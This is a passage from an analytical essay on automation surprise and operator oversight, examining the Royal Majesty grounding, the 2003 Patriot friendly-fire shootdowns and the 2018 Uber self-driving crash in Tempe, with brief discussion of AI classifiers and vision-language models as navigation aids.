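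Manufacturers have a stake in the outcome of this dispute. Woods and Sarter report that designers often responded to evidence of surprises by saying that the system had "performed as designed" or that the crew had behaved erratically. Both statements may be true of the cruise control incident, where every component worked and a tired driver forgot something. But the state diagram shows a fault that the designers could have removed.

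### Systems without written modes

Recent work applies these ideas to AI systems whose behaviour is not listed in any manual. Schrills and Franke argue that filtering shapes what an AI system acts on. If so, an operator can know which mode is active and still be wrong about what the system is responding to. Their model is still a proposal, so cockpit research is better evidence of how people behave.

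Two of the three conditions apply to such systems with little change. AI software that classifies objects or directs sensors routinely acts without an immediately preceding command, and its display may show only a symbol and a confidence score. The third condition, gaps in the operator's understanding, is a more serious problem than it was in the cockpit. A pilot who doesn't know about the 64-knot threshold can learn it in a minute and will then be right about every takeoff in that aircraft. The operator of a neural network mostly has to learn by watching it, and that knowledge may no longer hold after the developer retrains it. At the airline that Sarter and Woods surveyed, three slightly different versions of conventional software led to 54 reports of trouble. There the computer at least rejected the entry, so the pilot knew something was wrong. A retrained classifier accepts the same inputs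 as before but may give a different answer.

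## The Royal Majesty: a ship that lost satellite positioning without its crew noticing

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. The weather was clear, and the engines, steering and radar all worked. For about 33 hours, the autopilot had been steering by a position that no longer came from satellites, and nobody on the bridge had noticed. On the open ocean, a slightly wrong course looks the same as the right one, whereas an aircraft in the wrong mode eventually climbs or descends in a way its crew can see.

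The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), which draws on the ship's logs, equipment tests and the officers' testimony. Because the ship grounded in international waters, the board could only take part in a Coast Guard inquiry and could not demand witnesses or records. The evidence for what the officers saw and heard therefore comes mostly from their own testimony.

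### The voyage

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. A Raytheon GPS receiver supplied its position. An STN Atlas autopilot compared that position with a programmed route and steered the ship back whenever wind or current pushed it off course.

At 12:52 the receiver lost the satellites. It recovered briefly, then lost them for good at about 13:10. Investigators later found that the antenna cable had come away from its connector. The cable ran loose across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. The NTSB could not establish what had pulled it free. The cruise line had moved the antenna from the radar mast in February to get better reception, and the move may have exposed the cable to damage.

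Without satellites, the receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. On the Royal Majesty, a speed log and a gyrocompass supplied the speed and heading. The estimate did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The wind was blowing from the east-north-east, and the ship drifted west-south-west. The error of 17 miles in 33 hours amounts to a drift of about half a knot, on a ship travelling at 14 to 19 knots.

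The ship struck Rose and Crown Shoal at 22:25 on 10 June. Nobody was hurt and no oil spilled, but rough seas prevented ferries from taking the passengers off. Five tugs pulled the ship free nearly 24 hours later. The NTSB estimated the structural damage at about $2 million and the lost revenue at about $5 million.

### How the receiver signalled the change

When the receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. It also displayed the letters SOL, meaning it had no satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning. The letters stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage, but they were much smaller than the position figures, whose size and format did not change. The screen measured 3 by 3.5 inches and was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The receiver had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the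 installer had connected nothing to it.

The officers read this screen every hour to copy the position onto the paper chart, so over the voyage they read it about 30 times with the letters showing. All of them testified that they knew what SOL and DR meant but had not seen them.

The NTSB suggests an explanation based on the ship's earlier voyages. The same letters had often appeared for a few minutes when buildings or the ship's own structure blocked the satellites. When this happened, the map on the radar display jumped about and an autopilot alarm usually sounded. The officers had probably come to treat the alarm as the sign of a bad position and to pay little attention to the letters, but on this voyage the alarm never sounded. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had described this habit in 1980 as an inversion of primary and backup, in which people stop checking the main indicator because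 they expect the backup to alert them.

The receiver also sent a warning to the autopilot, which was not programmed to read it. Both manufacturers used NMEA 0183, an industry standard for messages between marine devices, but they interpreted it differently. Raytheon's receiver labelled every position as coming from a GPS device, even in dead reckoning, when it also changed a status character from valid to invalid. STN Atlas's designers assumed that a position with a GPS label came from satellites. They expected a receiver without satellite signals to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, so they did not have the autopilot check the status character. The standard had no code for dead reckoning among a receiver's operating modes. STN Atlas said it had known of a second radio receiver as the backup for GPS, but that nobody had told it about the fallback to dead reckoning.

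A receiver that could not estimate its position from speed and heading would have been safer here. Tests after the accident showed that, without those data, the receiver would have kept sending its last position. At the ship's speed, the autopilot's own estimate would have moved 200 metres from that frozen position within about half a minute and set off the alarm. Because the fallback kept the position moving plausibly, the autopilot could not detect the failure. The case closely fits Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously.

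### Two positions with one origin

The autopilot had an alarm meant to catch bad positions. It compared its own dead-reckoned position with the receiver's and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than a set limit, which was 200 metres on this voyage. Otherwise, it adopted the receiver's position and continued its dead reckoning from there.

Let $p_0$ be the last good satellite position, $v$ the velocity from the compass and speed log, and $u$ the drift that those inputs left out. After time $t$, the ship's true position $p$, the receiver's position $r$ and the autopilot's estimate $a$ are

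$$p = p_0 + \int_0^t (v+u)\,ds, \qquad r = p_0 + \int_0^t v\,ds, \qquad a = p_0 + \int_0^t v\,ds.$$

The alarm depends on the distance between $r$ and $a$, which stays at essentially zero however long the voyage lasts. The error that matters is the accumulated drift, the distance between $p$ and $r$. Even if the crew had set the limit as low as 10 metres, the alarm would have been silent. Partly correlated sensor errors make a fused position look more precise than it is, but here the two estimates shared their whole error, so their agreement was no evidence that either was right.

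Other checks had the same flaw. A second alarm would sound if the ship's position strayed too far from the route. But the autopilot kept the dead-reckoned position on the route, so the alarm could not detect that the ship itself had strayed. The hourly fixes on the chart were not an independent record, because the officers had copied them from the receiver. When the master, the ship's captain, compared the chart with the map on the radar display, the two matched because both used the receiver's position.

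For the crew, the change of data source amounted to an indirect mode change. Before the failure, the screen showed the ship's measured position. Afterwards, it showed in the same format the position the ship would have reached without drift. The mode change happened in a component in another room while the autopilot stayed in NAV mode, so an officer who checked the console would have seen the expected mode. All three conditions for automation surprise from the cockpit research were present, because the switch needed no command, its signs were weak and the officers did not know the limits of the alarm.

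The ship's speed log could measure sideways speed. The autopilot used this reading to correct for drift when it held a heading in COURSE mode, but in NAV mode it relied on the receiver's position to detect drift.

### The evidence outside the position display

During the last few hours, the officers had a good deal of evidence that did not depend on the GPS receiver.

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
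|---|---|---|
| 17:00 and 18:00 | The Loran-C receiver, which used radio signals from stations on land | The chief officer said he compared it with GPS and found a difference of about a mile |
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar echo close to where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should be | He took it for that buoy without seeing it |
| About 20:30 | A yellow light and then several high red lights to port | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing more |
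| 20:42 | A fishing boat's radio call to a cruise ship, giving its position | No confirmed reply |
| About 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout's report of blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged it and kept going |

The first buoy the chief officer expected was called BA, but the echo he saw on radar probably came from another, AR, 15 miles west-south-west of BA. By bad luck, the ship had drifted about that far in about that direction by early evening, so a radar map drawn around the wrong position placed the BA symbol almost on top of the AR echo. Glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from seeing the buoy. He told the master that the ship had passed BA and that he had detected it on radar. He did not say that he had failed to see it, and the master did not ask.

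The Loran-C testimony is harder to accept. At a steady drift, the ship would have been some 14 miles off course by 17:00, and after the grounding the Loran-C receiver showed the correct position. The NTSB found no sign of a malfunction in the receiver and concluded that the officers were not deliberately comparing it with the GPS receiver. Even the difference of a mile should have prompted questions, because the navigator expected the receivers to agree to within about 500 metres near the US coast. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, said that he did not use Loran-C to check GPS but regarded it as a backup for a GPS failure, which only works if someone knows that GPS has failed.

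Radar could have shown the crew Nantucket. One of the two main radars was on, and the second officer reduced its range from 12 miles to 6 soon after taking over. When the ship veered unexpectedly at 22:20, the master ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar at 12 miles and saw the island less than 10 miles away. The ship grounded before the helmsman could carry out the master's order to turn.

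The depth alarm might have given up to 40 minutes' warning if the officers had set it as they normally did, to sound when there were less than 3 metres of water under the keel. Investigators found it set to zero, the setting for harbours, where it would otherwise sound constantly. The depth recorder was also off. Nobody noticed either problem during the voyage. These were ordinary omissions unrelated to automation, and they would probably have been harmless if the position had been right.

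### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB wrote that the officers were, "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display." It named four probable causes: the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately in it, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

The investigation found that the second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks before the accident. He had three weeks of instruction on board, which also covered fire drills and maintenance. He had no classroom course, simulator training or test. STN Atlas sold such courses, but the cruise line had not bought one, and no international rule required it to. An officer who learns by watching colleagues on uneventful voyages gets little practice in recognizing a fault. The cruise line required officers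 to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not say how.

The NTSB criticized the officers' monitoring but also concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if its automation had been properly designed for its operators. Both judgements are reasonable, but they apply to different parts of the voyage. For the first day, the officers could see little but water, the main clue was a pair of small letters, and the GPS had worked well for more than three years. In the last two hours, the second officer had several direct signs that the displayed position was wrong, and he gave the master a false report. Better displays might have helped him, but standing orders already required him to call the master if a buoy did not appear.

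Because of the way the alarms had failed, the NTSB recommended that critical alarms continue until someone silences them, and that bridge systems compare independent position receivers and alert the crew when their positions differ. It also asked for failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how the failure of each component would affect the whole system. This analysis would have to cover the bridge as installed, because the fault arose from the interaction between two products that each worked as their makers intended.

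STN Atlas updated its message handling after the accident and took steps to keep receivers with a dead-reckoning fallback out of its systems. Later versions of NMEA 0183 added a mode character to position messages, with a separate value for dead reckoning. In 2007 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, adopted standards under which integrated navigation systems should check data against an independent source where one is available.

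### Satellite interference

A ship can also lose satellite positioning because someone interferes with the signal. Jamming drowns out the signal, which can switch a receiver to its fallback mode, much as the loose cable did. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, and the receiver calculates a wrong position that it marks as valid, so even an autopilot that reads the status character gets no warning.

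In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. The maritime data company Windward linked the grounding to GPS jamming because the ship's broadcast track contained erratic positions. Such a track can show that the position was false, but not what the officers saw on their displays or whether they doubted it.

The Royal Majesty's alarm would have caught a spoofed position that jumped by a mile, but it could have missed one that drifted gradually, because the autopilot restarted its own reckoning from each position it accepted. A second GPS receiver would protect against a loose cable but not against interference that reaches both antennas. The United States switched off Loran-C in 2010, but crews in its waters can still compare the satellite position with radar ranges to land, the depth and what they can see, all of which were available on the Royal Majesty.

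### AI on the bridge

Software that interprets camera images could in principle do some of this comparison with the outside world. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tested an aid for autonomous vessels that uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The system acts after an alarm, while a remote operator is still getting ready to take over. It shows the model a camera image with up to 15 short paths drawn on the water, and the model picks one or chooses to hold position. The operator can override the system at any time with a joystick.

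The researchers used 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. On a scale from 0 to 1 for understanding the scene, the best model scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds, while a faster one scored 0.83 in under six seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5 assigned these scores, and the top-scoring model was also GPT-5, at a higher reasoning setting, so the scores are less reliable for comparing companies than they appear. Choosing a path was harder, and the best model chose one that human raters found acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always stopping and 50% for always taking the path furthest to starboard. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap.

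Most of the poor answers involved small objects such as the diver's flag. Even then, the models sometimes gave sensible advice, such as slowing down, without recognizing the hazard. An operator who reads only the advice cannot tell that the model missed the flag, just as the chief officer could not tell from an echo where he expected one that he had the wrong buoy.

Christensen and colleagues also ran the system five times on a real vessel with operators in a control centre on shore. A person triggered the alarm by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. The operators thought aloud during the runs and gave interviews afterwards. Christensen and colleagues concluded that the display must show continuously and explicitly which mode is active and who has control, especially under time pressure. Operators had to divide their attention between the map and the camera view, and they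 asked for the hazard and the planned path to appear in the camera image. The five runs covered only one scenario, so they can suggest what a display needs but can't show how often operators would mistake a suggestion for an action already under way.

Handovers are a sensible place to look for such mistakes. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covered 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and found that unsafe operator actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. Earlier experiments cited by Christensen and colleagues found that taking over a highly automated inland vessel can require more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios, and that operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one.

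The IMO has been drafting a code for autonomous ships, which Zhang and colleagues describe as non-mandatory and scheduled for adoption in May 2026. The draft that Christensen and colleagues used requires a ship that leaves its intended operating conditions to enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operator. The Royal Majesty's receiver did both, but its notification was a one-second chirp and two small labels in another room. The rule's value therefore depends on what regulators accept as notification.

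## Patriot in 2003: automatic classification in a system given a new task

The US Army's Patriot is an air-defence system that combines a radar with guided missiles. Its crews may have about a minute to decide whether the computer has classified an object correctly, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty had more than a day to discover that their position was wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. In another incident, a US fighter attacked a Patriot radar.

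Patriot also did much of what the Army wanted from it. According to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting. Two of its eleven engagements, or nearly one in five, were against friendly aircraft.

### How Patriot divides the work

Patriot's radar detects objects, and its computer keeps a track of each one. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the operator can classify a track as friendly, unknown or hostile, or leave that to the computer. Both use the track's location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the computer ranks the threats and the operator must authorize each shot. In automatic engagement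 mode, the computer fires at any track that meets preset criteria unless the operator stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Ordinary aircraft do not fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley's main objection to automatic mode is that it is almost all or nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence how the computer conducts an engagement.

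### From aircraft to ballistic missiles

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Hawley had worked on studies suggesting that the computer's rules handled unusual or ambiguous cases too poorly for use against aircraft. From 1988, the Army upgraded the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles as well. These missiles arrive too fast for an operator to direct each step, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

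Hawley describes reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war as anecdotal. The Army was confident in automatic mode after the war, and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

The new task also changed what a classification implied. With an aircraft, a crew has to work out both what it is and whose it is. A ballistic missile heading for the crew's own side is hostile whoever built it, so classifying a track as a missile practically settles whether it is hostile. If the computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, the crew has less reason to check whose it is.

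How far a crew should trust such a classification depends on the traffic as well as the computer. Suppose that a battery tracks $h$ hostile missiles and $f$ friendly aircraft. The computer recognizes a hostile missile with probability $d$ and mistakes a friendly aircraft for one with probability $q$. The share of its missile warnings that are correct is then about

$$\frac{dh}{dh+qf}.$$

In an invented example, $d$ is 0.95, $q$ is 1 in 5,000 and $f$ is 10,000. If the enemy fires 20 missiles, the crew can expect 19 correct warnings and two false ones, so about 90% are correct. If the enemy fires one missile, only about 32% are correct. The computer is equally accurate in both cases, but a crew that learned to trust it in the first would trust it far too much in the second.

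### The loss of the Tornado

The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). It summarizes a Royal Air Force inquiry that had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

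The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A descending Tornado that did not answer IFF queries met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Coalition aircraft used two types of IFF signal, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. On the aircraft, ground crew had tested Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any IFF query during the mission. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed.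 The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would not have helped if the power failure had stopped both signals.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture that a data link would have given them. The inquiry believed that they would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had that picture. Waiting might also have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was changing and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

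According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but it counts from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, so the figures need not conflict. The official explanations differ more. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. In a statement to Parliament on the same day, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin said that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

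### The attacked radar and the F-18

Less is public about the attack on the Patriot radar. Fox News reported that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Kahn and colleagues add that the attackers mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. Patriot did not fire, and the identification error that led to the attack happened on the aircraft's side, so poor identification evidently endangered Patriot crews as well as pilots.

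A Patriot battery shot down the F-18 under a procedure meant to prevent another accident like the Tornado shootdown. Commanders wanted a second check before any shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

According to Hawley, the computer then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

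This was a case of mode confusion. In semi-automatic mode, the order would have prepared the launchers and the computer would have waited for authorization, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire. The change came from a safeguard the commanders had added, not from the computer switching modes by itself. The safeguard made a routine order the last step before a launch, but the wording of the order stayed the same. There were only four combinations of engagement mode and launcher state, so comparing state diagrams, as is done for cockpits, could have revealed the problem on paper.

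Hawley believes that the missile's own radar seeker searched for the nonexistent target and found the F-18 instead. This is not an official finding. If he is right, a working IFF on the F-18 might have made no difference, because the computer had reported a false target rather than misidentified the F-18. An Army board concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this unfair and based on hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

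### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley explains that alertness was only part of the problem. Patriot's operators had become supervisors of a largely automatic process, and the Army had not trained them for that job.

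*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes that job using Jens Rasmussen's three categories of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs no conscious control, such as entering a command. Rule-based behaviour is applying a stored rule to a familiar situation. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning through a situation that no available rule covers. Automation takes over most of the first two and leaves the third to the operator.

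Before 2003, however, Patriot training consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills," which mostly teach people to follow rules. Crews were therefore practising work that the computer already did. In the Tornado case, they needed to be able to doubt a classification that had met every rule and to think of another explanation for the missing IFF reply.

Hawley and colleagues also classify a switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode as trading control, in which the operator hands a whole function to the computer and must judge when to take it back. Crews whose training stressed trust in the system had little preparation for this. The report suggests teaching operators first to monitor and intervene, then to instruct the computer, and finally to plan, with time on the job after each stage. That would take much of a career, but Hawley says the Army moves operators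 out of these roles before they become proficient.

He also argued that the Army knew about classification errors but did not restrict automatic operation in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a classified report with a public summary. According to SpaceNews, the board found that Patriot had too much autonomy, that combat identification systems performed poorly, and that the military could not combine Patriot's data with those of other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes passages in which the board wrote that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled by the lack of a robust fix.

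Hawley says that he gave the warning in an unpublished paper in 1992, and that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him it had predicted everything. The version published in 2005 discusses the 2003 war, so it is not evidence of what the 1992 draft contained. But the Army was certainly aware of the subject, because its own research institute had published Hawley (1994) in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*. Hawley also concedes that specialists can predict what kinds of error will occur much better than when or how often. A commander facing real missiles would have found it hard to weigh such a warning against the risk of switching automatic mode off.

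### What changed afterwards

After the F-18's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews needed specific permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get it. In Hawley's view, this effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

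The Army came to accept that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators how to question a classification. It mostly added the new training to existing courses without making them much longer. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) had covered such training in detail, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not adopted the new approaches that specialists recommended. He added that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

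The British recommendations mainly addressed the missing information. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a control authority after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the IFF could fail. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations in May 2004. They would help a crew discover a fault like the Tornado's before flying within range of a battery, but they would not correct a false missile track like the one in the F-18 case.

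### The comparison with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job from ships. Kahn and colleagues compare it with Patriot to find out how much an organization's policies affect reliance on automation.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | A single mode | Separate sets of rules for sending IFF queries, assigning identities and removing false tracks |
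| Assisted engagement | Computer picks out threats, operator fires | The same |
| Automatic engagement | Computer fires unless the operator stops it | The same |
| Policy and training | Automatic engagement as the default, with rote drills | Several sailors help identify a track, and a training manual warns that IFF equipment may fail |

Because the functions are so similar, Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference in reliance to doctrine, staffing and training. They argue that the Army's choices favoured the system's output so strongly that requiring a person to authorize each shot gave little protection. They write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong identification. This fits the inquiry's account of the Tornado, in which the Patriot crew launched the missile. If so, forbidding automatic engagement would not alone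 have saved the aircraft.

Relying on human judgement, as the Navy prefers, has also failed. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian ships, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They note that other studies also blame the design of the display. Their comparison appeared shortly before another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024.

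The comparison is persuasive about the Army but less so about the contrast between the services. Aegis crews can switch on parts of automatic identification separately, and one part can be limited to a chosen area. This is closer to the finer control that Hawley found missing in Patriot, so some of the difference between the services may come from the equipment. The 1991 Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote also advises crews to send as many aircraft as possible to a contact that does not answer IFF, but to assume it is an enemy if time is short. With a minute to decide about the Tornado, a crew following that advice would probably have fired too. A handful of accidents also cannot show which policy is safer without some count of the engagements each service handled correctly.

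### How much was due to automation?

Assigning percentages to the causes of the Tornado's loss would not mean much, because several different changes could each have saved it. The inquiry's firmest conclusion was that a Mode 4 IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. Narrower classification criteria might have kept the missile symbol off the screen, and a data link or a decision to wait would have given the crew a better chance of seeing the mistake. Automation contributed by identifying an aircraft that gave no IFF reply as a missile, but bad information and the crew's isolation also contributed.

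Automation explains more of the F-18 case than of the Tornado case. If Hawley's account is right, the computer created the target and then fired because of an order that the director thought was harmless. Pressure probably made the director's lapse more likely, and it made the Patriot crew in the Tornado case reluctant to wait, since waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks for an earlier cause in how the military buys software. Contractors develop it to fixed requirements, and operators often have little say until final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. His clearest example is from the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers. A timing error had grown as the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written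 a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. Hawley makes a similar criticism of military development. This criticism fits the all-or-nothing automatic mode well, but not the standby procedure, which commanders introduced during the 2003 war.

Better training would have helped with both losses, though Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job. He still supports automatic engagement against a mass attack of ballistic missiles, where people could not keep up. Deciding when those conditions apply is difficult, and much of that work has to happen before the crew sees a target. Before the war, the people who set the computer's criteria could have considered how many of Iraq's weapons resembled a descending Tornado, which a crew could not have estimated in one minute.

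## The 2018 Tempe crash: a self-driving car that kept reclassifying a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car's software had changed its classification of her repeatedly in less than six seconds and never reached the right one. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. Patriot's computer had displayed a wrong classification long enough for its crews to act on it, but the Tempe operator was shown none of the changes. She was also looking down for most of those six seconds.

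Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed the system in a Volvo XC90. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car drove itself on routes Uber had mapped. The operator had to watch the road, hold her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and the streetlights were on.

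### The last six seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data. "Other" was the software's label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Lidar detects her; stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
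| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around her; a one-second delay in braking begins, with no alert |
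| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the delay ends, an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel, which switches the automation off |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before hitting the pedestrian, but only because its route turned right at the next junction.

### Why the predicted path kept restarting

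The car had a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as eight radars and eleven cameras. The software fused their data to detect and classify objects, prioritizing some sensors over others and recent observations over older ones. It then predicted each object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

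The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software stopped using an object's past positions whenever its classification changed. Estimating a velocity takes at least two positions, so after each change the software could not estimate one and predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. Whenever a classification lasted long enough to build up a short history, the software used the goal for that class and predicted that she would move along the lane, although she was walking across it.

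The discarded positions were worth a good deal, as a rough calculation from the NTSB's measurements shows. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median when the radar detected her. When she entered the left through lane 1.7 seconds later, she was about 20 feet from it, so she was crossing at about 5.9 feet per second. If she kept going, her distance from the kerb 3.9 seconds later would be

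$$20 + 5.9 \times 3.9 \approx 43 \text{ feet}.$$

The car's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet from the kerb. A straight line through two of the pedestrian's positions was enough to predict, while the car was still 243 feet away, that she would be in front of it. Even within the software's limits on braking, the car could have stopped in about 140 feet. Real measurements are noisier than this calculation assumes, and she might have stopped walking, but the prediction would have been a good reason to slow down.

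Streetsblog (2019) quoted investigators as saying that the software's design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." According to the NTSB's final report, the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but assigned them no goal of crossing. It might still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, provided that it continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

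Unstable classifications are a common problem in software that learns to recognize objects from data. A learned classifier typically gives each class a score and reports the class with the highest one. If an object scores 0.41 for vehicle and 0.39 for other, and then 0.39 and 0.41 on the next reading, the label changes even though the evidence has hardly changed. A person pushing a bicycle at night is likely to get such close scores because she has features of more than one class. A brief flicker between labels would do little harm in most software, but in this car it also erased the software's record of the object's motion.

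Designers can require a new class to score highest for several readings before the label changes, but this also delays the correction of a wrong label. Keeping an object's motion history when its label changes avoids that delay, and Uber adopted this approach after the crash. It also added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation, which ran the crash data through software from September 2018, the car recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The software contained other improvements too, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

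### A delay before hard braking

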